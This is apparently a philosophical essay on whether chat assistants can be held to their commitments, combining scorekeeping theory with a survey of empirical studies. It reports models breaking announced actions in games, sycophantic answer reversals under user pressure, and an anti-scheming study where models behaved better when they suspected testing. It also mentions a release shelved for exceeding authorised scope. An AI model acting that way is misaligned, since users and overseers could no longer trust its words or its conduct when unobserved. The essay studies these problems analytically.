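Strijbos and de Bruin (2010), in *Making Folk Psychology Explicit*, use Brandom's scorekeeping to describe how people understand one another's actions. In their first example, a man asks a woman why she got up so early. She says that she has an early shift, and he says "Oh, right, of course." On the usual account, he has silently worked out that she wants to be at work on time and believes that getting up early will achieve this. Strijbos and de Bruin think he has only accepted that she has an early shift and that she should therefore get up early. That inference would hold for anyone with an early shift, and it doesn't mention her mind.

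Strijbos and de Bruin borrow a second example from the philosopher Robert Gordon. Two friends are walking up a mountain trail when one stops, says "Go back!" and turns around. The other follows while looking up the trail for the reason, and sees a grizzly bear. The bear is a reason for both of them to turn back. Strijbos and de Bruin then change the animal. If it is a raccoon, and the friend who turned around first can't stand raccoons, it makes sense to say she *wants* to avoid them, because others don't share her reason. If it is a large bearded man in a furry coat, it makes sense to say she *believed* there was a bear, because the speaker rejects the claim she acted on. So interpreters start from shared facts and the score, and ascribe a desire or a belief when these no longer explain what someone did.

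A theorist can always add a belief and a desire to an explanation, and Strijbos and de Bruin allow that this is sometimes odd but never wrong. Their claim is about what interpreters ordinarily do. They think this claim also removes the reason to suppose that a hidden mechanism in the brain ascribes beliefs all the time, but a defender could answer that the mechanism works unnoticed. Tooming, in *Mental State Attribution for Interactionism*, criticises the related proposal that people need such ascriptions to make sense of behaviour that departs from norms. One reason to doubt it is that people also ascribe beliefs they share. "She thinks the shop closes at five, so she'll be there by four" is a sensible forecast when the shop does close at five.

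Still, the model fits one way people talk about chatbots. A customer who trusts the shop's assistant tells her friend, "You have 90 days." Once she has doubts, she says, "The assistant thinks you have 90 days." She says this mainly to warn her friend that the claim is the assistant's and that she isn't making it herself, though it sounds like a report on the assistant's mind.

Starting from shared facts is also harder with an assistant than with a friend on a trail. The customer can see the coat on her chair and the date on the receipt, but the assistant can respond only to the text in its context and the pages it can open. She would do better to ask what information the assistant has before asking what it believes.

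### From word to conduct

These accounts fit together into a mechanism. In this invented case, a new clerk joins the shop:

1. She tells a customer that returns run for 90 days.
2. The customer and the clerk's colleagues rely on this and would complain if she refused a coat on day 60.
3. She knows that they would, so she reminds herself of the limit when a coat comes in.
4. If she refuses one anyway, somebody objects. She takes the coat or openly withdraws the claim, and is more careful next time.
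5. As a result, anyone who knows what she has said can usually predict what she will do.

Suppose that she at first breaks her word in 40% of cases, and that each reproach cuts the rate by a fifth. After five reproaches the rate is 0.40 × 0.8⁵, or about 13%, and after ten it is about 4%. People's record of her commitment hasn't changed, but the forecast of her conduct has moved toward it because they objected when she broke her word. If she withdraws the claim instead, the record moves toward her conduct. If nobody notices her lapses, the record and the 40% rate both stay the same.

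### What an earlier answer does within a conversation

An assistant's earlier words can directly influence what it does later in a conversation, because they stay in its context. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues showed that this happens whether or not the earlier words were right. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime, and the models usually answered before explaining. In one case GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime, and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 said that it doesn't.

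In this test, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers called this snowballing, since one early error led to further errors that the model would not otherwise have made. Asking the models to reason before they answered prevented many of the mistakes.

A later test suggests that the problem isn't limited to hasty verdicts. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When task instructions were revealed piece by piece over several turns, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got complete instructions at the start. The models tended to produce a full answer before they had the details, and then relied on it too much as the details arrived. Putting all the pieces into one message restored most of the performance, so dividing the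 instructions wasn't itself the problem. Two models trained to reason at length before answering had the same difficulty. All of these models are old by now, and neither study shows how often the best current ones do the same.

Both the clerk and the model tend to stick to what they have said. The clerk does so because people rely on her, and she can take back a mistake. A snowballing model would defend its verdict whether or not anyone relied on it. A scorekeeper who challenges the verdict is given a wrong multiplication as the reason for it, and credits the model with entitlement on that basis. In the returns case, the assistant's statement that the returns page gives 90 days might have arisen the same way, so the customer should check the page.

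A forecaster who knows about snowballing can still predict that a model will produce support for a wrong verdict, and sometimes what sort of support. A user's doubt can have the opposite effect and make a model give up an answer, right or wrong. Which effect is stronger has to be tested in each case.

### What one customer's correction changes

When a customer reproaches the clerk, the next customer benefits. But if a customer persuades the assistant on day 60 that it contradicted itself, her correction affects only that instance. Even if five hundred customers each made the same correction, the assistant would be as likely as before to fail the next one. Some products save notes on a user and add them to her later conversations, so a correction may last longer for her, but it still doesn't help anyone else.

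Developers can change the model for all customers at once by training it further. Some of that training uses customers' feedback on earlier replies, so their reproaches could apparently reach the model this way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

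A thumbs-down records only that a user was displeased, whereas the customer who complains on day 60 objects that the refusal contradicts an earlier answer. Someone who rates a single reply may miss a contradiction with another and may well prefer a pleasant falsehood. Training on such ratings makes a model more agreeable and may make its words a worse guide to what it will do. Ratings would work more like the clerk's reproaches if raters saw whole conversations, or several side by side, and marked the contradictions.

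### Written standards of conduct

Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. During training, people or other models grade sample replies against such a document. To the extent that this training works, someone who has read the document can predict how the model will behave.

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested how closely language models follow their developers' documents about model behaviour. They extracted more than 100 statements from these documents, generated prompts to test each one, and ran the prompts on 16 models from six developers. They used the developers' own models as judges, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's document when judged by the company's own model. Compliance differed between providers by as much as 20 percentage points.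 However, a judge trained by the same company may have the same blind spots as the model it judges.

The documents predict a model's behavior less well when their principles conflict. For the 2025 paper *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 prompts that set one legitimate value against another, such as requests for business advice in which profit and fairness conflict. The models' replies diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and on those prompts OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's own document far more often than on the others. Models used to judge compliance also disagreed about what the document required. The shop's written returns limit left the same kind of question open. People settle many such doubts by arguing about cases. A company can settle them by revising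 the document and training again. Until it does, a forecaster should count how often the models respond each way.

### Shaping and holding to account

One objection is that training is a causal process in which developers adjust numbers in a program until its output changes, and nobody is being held to anything. McGeer herself distinguishes between complying with norms and regulating oneself by them. A squirrel that runs up a tree when a dog barks does what a rational squirrel should, and a forecaster can predict it on that basis, but it complies blindly. People can also state a norm, argue about what it requires and then try to meet it. On the objector's view, a trained model talks but still complies blindly, as the squirrel does.

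The usual reply is that people are shaped too. Strijbos and de Bruin describe how a caregiver helps a toddler into his shoes when they are about to go out and beckons him to the table when dinner is ready, well before he can treat either fact as a reason to act. Huebner thinks that much of what Zawidzki credits to mindshaping rests on learning from reward and punishment, which people share with other animals, and he sees a great deal of continuity between the two. So a disposition that came from reward doesn't by itself show that its owner isn't answerable for anything, because then no adult would be answerable either.

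But the reply shows only where answerability can begin. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* notes that Zawidzki's mindshaping has to shape an agent's mind and not merely her behaviour. The toddler shows the difference a few years later, when he complains that his father promised ice cream and isn't wearing shoes either. For McGeer, a competent member of the practice both learns from correction and corrects others. A language model does something close to both within a conversation, since it can accept a customer's point and can tell her that she has misread the date on her receipt. Training has no such exchange built in. A reply that objects to the grading gets a grade like any other, and it changes the document only if a developer reads it and agrees.

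McGeer also argues that people who respond to resentment and reproach show that others can regulate them, and that this, together with a minimum of competence, makes them responsible agents and fair targets of blame. This seems to favour the model, since chat assistants respond to reproach very readily and often apologise too much. But her premise concerns a disposition to adjust action as well as words. An assistant that apologises for refusing the label and then refuses again has shown only that reproach produces apologies. A tester could check whether it prints more labels after a reproach in the same conversation. Even if it did, the rate would return to its earlier level in the next conversation. Users could therefore reasonably hold the assistant to what it said earlier in the same conversation, but they would have to restate the commitment in a new one.

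The objection also affects prediction, because a model that works from a norm should extend it to cases its training never covered, while a model with only a trained habit can be expected to fail in cases the habit doesn't cover. Bronson Schoen and colleagues tried to produce models that work from a norm in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a short list of principles against covert rule-breaking before acting. On tests unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

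This large fall came in new situations, as one would hope from a model that applies a norm. But after the training, the models also remarked more often in their reasoning that somebody was probably testing them, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. People also behave better when watched, and the clerk is reliable partly because she fears reproach. Her colleagues can rely on her when the shop is empty because some of her good conduct has become habit or conviction. It is uncertain how much of the models' improvement would last without an apparent observer, so a forecaster who relied on the 0.4% for unobserved work would be taking a risk.

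## Clear commitments with unpredictable behaviour

An assistant that says "we accept returns for 90 days" has made a claim that anyone in the conversation can write down. Its behaviour is harder to predict, because it may depend on how a customer words her question, whether she doubts the answer, and whether the assistant's next step is a reply or an action. Researchers have measured these effects in real models and found that the gap between what a model says and what it does varies widely across kinds of task.

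### The same question in other words

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions from four standard tests, two on factual knowledge and two on mathematics, and then asked the same questions in paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original and ran two automatic checks that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same thing. The models always chose the most likely token, so random draws could not explain a change of answer.

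Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but it changed the grades on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. The average changes less because gains and losses cancel. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right can get 10 of those wrong and 10 others right after rewording, which leaves its score at 70 although a fifth of its grades have changed.

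These figures probably understate how often the models contradicted themselves. Answers to the knowledge questions were graded only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that named two different wrong years for the same event counted as consistent. The models were fairly old, up to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and newer ones may do better.

Each of these answers is clear on its own. A customer who asks "how long do I have to return a coat?" and is told 90 days can hold the assistant to that, and one who asks "what's the deadline for sending a coat back?" and is told 30 days can hold it to 30. To predict the assistant's next answer, a forecaster would have to know which wording the customer will use, and he usually doesn't.

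A model can change its wording without changing its claim. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs on an identical prompt with random sampling turned off. The texts overlapped heavily (average similarity 0.89 out of 1), so much of the difference was probably phrasing. A forecaster who counted "90 days" and "ninety days" as two answers would overestimate how much the model's answers vary.

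### A problem told in pieces

Longer conversations add another source of uncertainty. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found a 39% drop in performance when simulated users gave their instructions piece by piece. They also asked whether the models had become worse or only more erratic. In one of their problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour after melting, so he needs five hours. When the problem is given piece by piece, the melting is mentioned last. A model that has already answered "three hours" should then withdraw that answer, and anyone keeping track of its commitments could see this.

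The researchers ran every instruction ten times on each model. They used the 90th percentile of the scores as the model's best-case score and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Dividing the instructions lowered the best-case score by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of a single instruction differed by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

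Turning off random sampling reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction was divided across a conversation, about 30 points of unreliability remained, even with the simulated user's randomness also turned off.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) later applied the same two measures to ten newer models. When the models answered from memory, dividing the question made them uniformly worse but no more erratic. When they could look things up, their unreliability rose, by 5.1 to 7.8 points in one set-up. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that a mediating program that clarified the user's intent for the assistant improved both reliability and performance. Apparently, long conversations do not inherently make models erratic. A forecaster should therefore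 test the assistant as the shop runs it, because a figure for the bare model could overstate or understate the assistant's reliability.

### When a customer doubts the answer

When a user doubts a model's answer, the model may give up a right answer or correct a wrong one, and a forecaster needs to know how often it does each. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both rates in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model wrote a reply before Lee recorded its final answer. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens in its reply, it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

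Whether doubt helps overall follows from simple arithmetic. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, gives up a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, then its accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the gain is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. Doubt helps as long as *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), which is about 76% here.

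These rates are little help in deciding whether a particular customer should double-check, as the shop's assistant shows. Suppose that when customers double-check, it switches from either answer to the other 40% of the time. Double-checking then lowers a customer's chance of ending up with the right answer from 70% to 54% if the shop's policy is 90 days, and raises it from 30% to 46% if the policy is 30 days. In both cases, a customer whose assistant changes its answer crosses out one claim and enters another. She records no fault, because withdrawing a claim after a challenge is a proper move.

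*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with their reasoning modes off. The user asked a question neutrally, then pushed a particular answer for three turns, more directly each time. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing that answer, excluding those in which it had endorsed it before any pressure.

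| What the user pushed | Model ended up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a fact that one can look up | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that a single clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that only several clues together refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

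The kind of question explained far more of the variation than the choice of model. The style of pressure explained almost none, although the researchers tried 13 versions, including false appeals to authority and displays of despair. The last row mostly doesn't show broken commitments, because a model that goes along with someone's personal decision may not have said anything against it earlier.

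In the hard puzzles, a model must combine between 4 and 16 clues to refute a claim such as "the Dane owns the dog". Models gave in on 35.5% of the hard puzzles they could not solve, but on only 3.5% of those they could. At maximum reasoning effort, neither of the two models that Yang and colleagues ran again gave in on any of the hard puzzles. So in most of the concessions, the model gave up its own guess for a confident user's guess. A scorekeeper would say that the model never had much entitlement to its original answer. A forecaster who knows which puzzles the model can solve can predict its concessions quite well.

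What the doubter says also matters. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the effect of expressing doubt with and without offering another answer. On short factual questions with brief replies, asking again or saying "I think that's wrong" corrected almost no wrong answers, while supplying the correct answer corrected many. Tran followed 81 of Qwen2.5-7B's errors that remained after the question was repeated once. Starting a new chat corrected none of them, and stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%. Lee's models corrected themselves far more often, but they had room to reason. Reasoning can solve a mathematics problem, but it may not recover a forgotten fact such as an actor's name.

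Philippe Laban and three colleagues had already studied bare doubt in the FlipFlop experiment, published as *Are You Sure?* (2023). According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models in that experiment reversed about 46% of their answers and lost 17% of their accuracy on average. They reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, and the most effective wording of the challenge did almost three times as much damage as the least effective. Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across assistants trained on human ratings and traced it partly to raters who preferred agreeable replies to accurate ones. Newer figures for bare doubt are lower, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and explicit false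 claims changed 15–34%.

*FIGS* (2026) found that eight of the most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were still often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but most of them then made the opposite mistake, being too cold, more often. A model can also be firm without judging well. Of the image-reading models tested in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often, but it also accepted correct ones least often.

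Pressure sometimes makes it unclear what a model is committed to. OLMo-2 7B, one of Lee's models, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only about 20% of its right answers. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the reverse in reasoning models, whose written reasoning stayed correct through eight turns of pushback while the stated answer changed to a wrong one. A customer who sees only the final answer should record that as the assistant's commitment. If she also sees the reasoning, she has two incompatible claims and should ask which one the assistant stands by.

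### From announcement to action

The gap is bigger when the model has to act on what it said. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models play six standard games from economics over ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. When all five players were copies of the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game.

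| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (reward depends on the least effort anyone makes) | 61.9% (one player must pay or all lose) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward depends on the least effort anyone makes) | 96.7% (the shared restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (a lake that overfishing destroys) | 98.6% (a bar that is fun only when under half attend) |

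Someone who had watched Claude Opus 4.6 keep its word a thousand times in one game would have predicted its behaviour badly in another. Earlier rounds of the same game can also be misleading. In the restaurant game, Claude's players broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches matched the private plan, so someone who read the plans could have predicted them. But the model generated the plans too, and Shi and colleagues caution that they may not show what produced the action.

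These breaches are less shocking than the percentages make them seem, because everyone knew that players could announce anything without penalty. A scorekeeper could treat the announcements as part of the bluffing, as in poker, where players don't owe one another an honest account of their cards. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. When players disagree about whether saying "cheap" commits anyone, the commitments themselves become less clear.

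Other researchers compare the values that models endorse with the choices they make. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics for this comparison. A *stated preference* is what somebody professes in general, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices in concrete cases suggest. For example, a model might say that honesty matters more than kindness and then praise a friend's bad painting. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the size of this discrepancy depends heavily on how the questions are asked. Letting models answer "neither" to the general question made their statements match their choices much better, because it removed weak preferences. Letting them answer "it depends" in the concrete cases made many of them do so constantly, and the correlation between statements and choices fell to around zero or below. Forcing a model to choose between two values can therefore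 make it state a commitment it would not have volunteered, which it then breaches in concrete cases.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) describes promises that fail because the agent has no means of keeping them. If the shop's assistant promises to email the customer on Friday but has no access to email, its promise is clear, but nobody who knows the software would rely on it.

### Being given a limit and accepting one

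Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Such a limit is only an instruction that somebody gives the model. For example, a shop may write "never refund more than £100 without asking" into its assistant's context. If the assistant then refunds £150 without asking, it has disobeyed an instruction but hasn't broken a promise, because it never made one.

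If the assistant first replies, "Understood, I'll ask before refunding more than £100," the manager can now attribute a commitment to the assistant itself, and the refund is incompatible with it. Less explicit acceptance may be enough. Taking the shilling counted as enlisting, and starting work under a posted rule may likewise count as accepting the rule. But two scorekeepers could reasonably disagree about whether starting work is acceptance, while the explicit reply leaves no room for doubt.

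This affects how to read the best-known figure on broken promises by language models. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on single rounds of the same six games, and on average they departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned those announcements to give every model the same opportunities, so on a strict score the models had promised nothing. If they hadn't made a promise, it is less surprising that most of their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking one.

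Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned promises to break their own too. They may be right, but a model's own announcement could influence it more, since it follows from the model's own plan. Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because they used different models and only one repeated the games. A researcher could give the same model the same game twice, once with an assigned announcement and once with one it chose, to test whether choosing the announcement affects whether the model keeps it.

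*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests a case in between. A user states a lasting constraint, several turns on other matters follow, and a later task shows whether the model still applies the constraint once it can restate it. Most of the models stayed stable, but one clearly did not. Restating a rule isn't the same as accepting it, since a pupil can recite a rule he means to ignore. But an assistant that answers "what limit are you working under?" with "£100" has described its own conduct, and the manager can fairly hold it to that.

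### Does an explanation help anyone predict?

Researchers can test quite directly whether a commitment is evidence about behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) uses an example from earlier work, in which a model is asked whether dolphins swim and answers "yes, all aquatic animals swim". A reader will then expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers no, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, although its first answer was correct.

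A scorekeeper makes the same inference, but uses it to track the model's commitments. She counts "starfish swim" among them because it follows from the model's statements. The test therefore compares what follows from an explanation with the model's later answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced two measures for this. *Generality* measures how far an explanation lets a reader infer answers to other questions, and *precision* measures how well those inferences match the model's actual answers.

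High precision would not show that the explanation had helped, because a reader might have guessed just as well without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor guess twice. In its notation, *P* is the predictor, *x* the original question, *y* the model's answer, *e* its explanation and *x*′ the new question:

- Without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)
- With the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

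Any improvement from the first guess to the second comes from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar design to both human users and models.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran such a comparison with five models as predictors, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They had to predict how Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B would respond to altered versions of a prompt. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. The researchers also trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and these were often wrong.

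In this test, good forecasters made worse predictions when the commitments were clearer. This may not carry over to ordinary answers, because the prompts were ones on which the models had behaved oddly or made mistakes, where a true explanation is probably hardest to give. The result also doesn't show that a model's answers are poor evidence about its later ones, since the predictors saw the answer both times. People run a similar risk, since their guesses from one answer to another were orderly but often wrong about language models.

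Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on the relations between answers instead of on each answer alone. They say this training could include making a model's behaviour consistent with its own descriptions of it. If that worked, a model's explanation would become better evidence about the model, but it would commit the model to the same things as before.

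### Beliefs held by degrees, or for one conversation

An interpretationist can reply that unstable behaviour doesn't rule out belief, since people also hold beliefs with less than full confidence. A credence of 0.70 gave the wrong forecast of the assistant's first answers, but degrees of belief might still explain which answers it abandons when challenged. Lee's results partly support this. The probability a model gave its chosen letter before any challenge predicted fairly well whether it would later abandon a right answer. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, this probability scored 0.80 for Qwen3-4B with long replies. But the model still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given at least 90% probability, not much below the 13.6% for all its right answers.

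*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, and gave far more weight to advice against it than to advice for it. Both patterns violate Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational agent revises its credences. Forecasters can still describe such a system with credences, but they can't predict how the credences will change by assuming the system is rational.

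It is also unclear which number would be the credence. Tran took four measures that researchers commonly treat as confidence and applied them to the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B:

- The confidence that the model stated fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy didn't change.
- The probability of the exact words of its answer often rose in the same turns.
- A reading of its internal activity, which Tran had fitted to separate right first answers from wrong ones, rose when the model kept a wrong answer and also when it switched to the right one.
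- The probability it gave to "true", when asked whether its own answer was true, barely moved unless the user pushed a wrong answer.

Tran concludes that these can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. The third finding is the weakest of the four, because it held up on fresh questions for only one of the models. An interpretationist can fairly reply that people's words, bets and hesitations don't always agree either, and that the right credence is whichever one best explains the behaviour as a whole. But the interpretationist can then no longer read the credence off any one measure, and so loses some predictions and has to decide which behaviour to forecast. In a study Tran cites, a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later give or withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right.

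The interpretationist can also confine a belief to a single conversation, which explains why two instances give different answers to the same question. This works well for simple facts, where the models in Yang's study almost never gave in. The persistent errors Tran found recurred in a new chat, so for those questions the interpretationist doesn't need to confine the belief to one conversation.

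The reply becomes weaker when the instance changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports how Gemma 3 27B answered test questions after various conversations. With no earlier conversation, it got 99.0% of general factual questions right and 77.8% of questions about chakras, the energy centres of Indian religious tradition. After a conversation about chakras, it got 95.0% of the general questions right and none of those about chakras. Its accuracy on questions about its own identity also fell, from 90.0% to 63.3%. A forecaster who had assigned beliefs at the start would have had to revise some of them, and could not have worked out which ones from the topic of the conversation alone.

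He can keep dividing beliefs by conversation, subject and turn, and the attributions will fit better each time, but he will be able to predict less from them. If he says the assistant believes in a 90-day limit only until somebody objects, he can't use that belief to predict what it will say after an objection. A list with a separate belief for every turn soon takes as long to write down as the answers themselves, so it fails Dennett's test for a real pattern.

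The game results are less of a problem for the interpretationist than they may seem. Players who planned to announce one thing and do another had an intention that predicted their action, and one purpose of the intentional stance is to attribute intentions to liars. In these cases the interpretationist can predict the action correctly and the scorekeeper can record the commitment correctly, even though the announcement misled anyone who relied on it.

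### How unreliable can a speaker be?

The scorekeeper's record of what a model has claimed doesn't depend on how likely the model is to act on its claim. But she has to know what it claimed, and that requires it to use words fairly regularly. Suppose she wanted to establish from one conversation, with no prior assumptions, that an instance uses "90 days" to mean ninety days. She could ask yes-or-no questions about the return limit, such as whether she can return a coat on day 60 or day 100. A speaker who means ninety days answers correctly a share *q* of the time, while one who attaches no meaning to the words is right half the time.

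Each answer then gives, on average, 1 − H(*q*) bits of evidence for the hypothesis of meaning over that of guessing, where H is the measure applied to Dennett's noisy bars. To go from even odds to about 100 to 1, she needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so she must ask about 6.6 ÷ (1 − H(*q*)) questions.

| Share of correct answers | Questions she needs |
|---|---|
| 94% | 10 |
| 70% | 56 |
| 60% | 229 |
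| 55% | about 920 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

There is no exact level of reliability at which a speaker's words lose their meaning. But few customers will ask 56 questions about a coat, and at 55% nobody could keep score in practice. This practical limit is the *reliability floor*, below which no one can tell what a speaker has said and so no one can hold the speaker to it.

Customers, however, already know English, and the assistant learned its words from people who used them in the usual way. A customer who hears "90 days" can write it down after one sentence. If the assistant later says in the same conversation that she can't return the coat on day 60, she can tell that it has contradicted itself instead of wondering whether "90 days" means something else. The floor therefore applies mainly to the model's use of language as a whole, and a single instance can fall well below it on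 one topic and still be understandable. The conflicting paraphrases that Faghih and colleagues collected are far above the floor in this sense, since any reader can see that the answers conflict.

A speaker can use words with their usual meaning and still almost never act on them. In the restaurant game, the Llama players broke 98.4% of their announcements, typically by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. These announcements count as broken because "expensive" kept its meaning in the players' private plans, almost all of which stated one action to announce and another to take. An interpreter who saw only the announcements and the orders might charitably conclude that "expensive" was their word for cheap, as with the "yawl" in Davidson's example.

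Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter also needs speakers to be mostly right about their surroundings. This requirement is weaker for a language model, because its readers already know the language it uses, but it still applies. If a new kind of agent used words nobody else had used, and neither its reports nor its actions fitted them, no one could work out what it had committed itself to.

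So a commitment doesn't depend on what we predict about any one claim or any one kind of conduct, even conduct that goes wrong nearly every time. But attributing a commitment does require some predictions about the assistant's behaviour. Someone who records "90 days" as the assistant's commitment on returns is already predicting that it will usually treat day 60 as within 90 days when it talks about returns, though she need not predict that it will print the label.

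## Predictable behaviour where the commitment is absent, pretended or contradicted

A model can also be easier to predict than to hold to a commitment. A forecaster who attributes beliefs and desires to the model may predict its behaviour accurately even if it has claimed nothing, has only pretended to claim something, or has claimed the opposite of what the forecaster thinks it believes.

### Lines that a character speaks

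Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to play a sea captain of 1750 who is convinced that the Earth is hollow. A forecaster can attribute to the captain that belief and a desire to get inside, and predict that he will sail for the pole and sneer at mapmakers. But the scorekeeper doesn't treat the assistant as committed to the claim that the Earth is hollow. If the user later ends the role-play and asks what lies beneath the crust, the assistant can answer "the mantle" without contradicting itself.

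In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing all conversation with such systems in this way. They mainly discuss *base models*, which have not been trained as assistants but play the helpful assistant described in a hidden opening passage. They attribute beliefs to the character and none to the model. In one of their examples, a model says that France are the football world champions because its training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022. The model is playing a truthful person who believes what a well-informed person believed in 2018. Shanahan later said that this framing lets people use everyday mental words "with a degree of impunity".

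Even if the helpful assistant is a part too, its 90-day answer is binding in a way that the captain's geography is not, because a pretence cancels a claim only if both sides know about it. This holds whoever turns out to bear the assistant's claims. An actor who says "I'll pay you on Friday" on stage owes nothing because the audience knows that it is watching a play. A swindler who poses as a bank inspector is acting as well, but the householder who lets him in can hold him to every word, because she never agreed to watch a performance, and neither did the customer who asked about her coat. Shanahan and colleagues make a related point about harm. A user who has sent real money to a real bank account would find little consolation in learning that the agent was only playing a role.

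### A game of twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game in which a person asks a chat system to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and keep to it, but the system picks nothing and works out each answer only when asked, so that it fits the answers already given.

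An invented game with six possible objects shows what happens.

| Question | Answer | Objects that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | dog, horse, trout, oak, kettle, bicycle |
| Is it alive? | Yes | dog, horse, trout, oak |
| Is it an animal? | Yes | dog, horse, trout |
| Does it live on land? | Yes | dog, horse |

The person gives up and asks what the object was, and the system outputs "a horse". She then regenerates the reply, which discards it and produces another from the same conversation. The new reply is "a dog". Both objects fit every answer the system had given, but if it had chosen one at the start, both replies would have named the same object.

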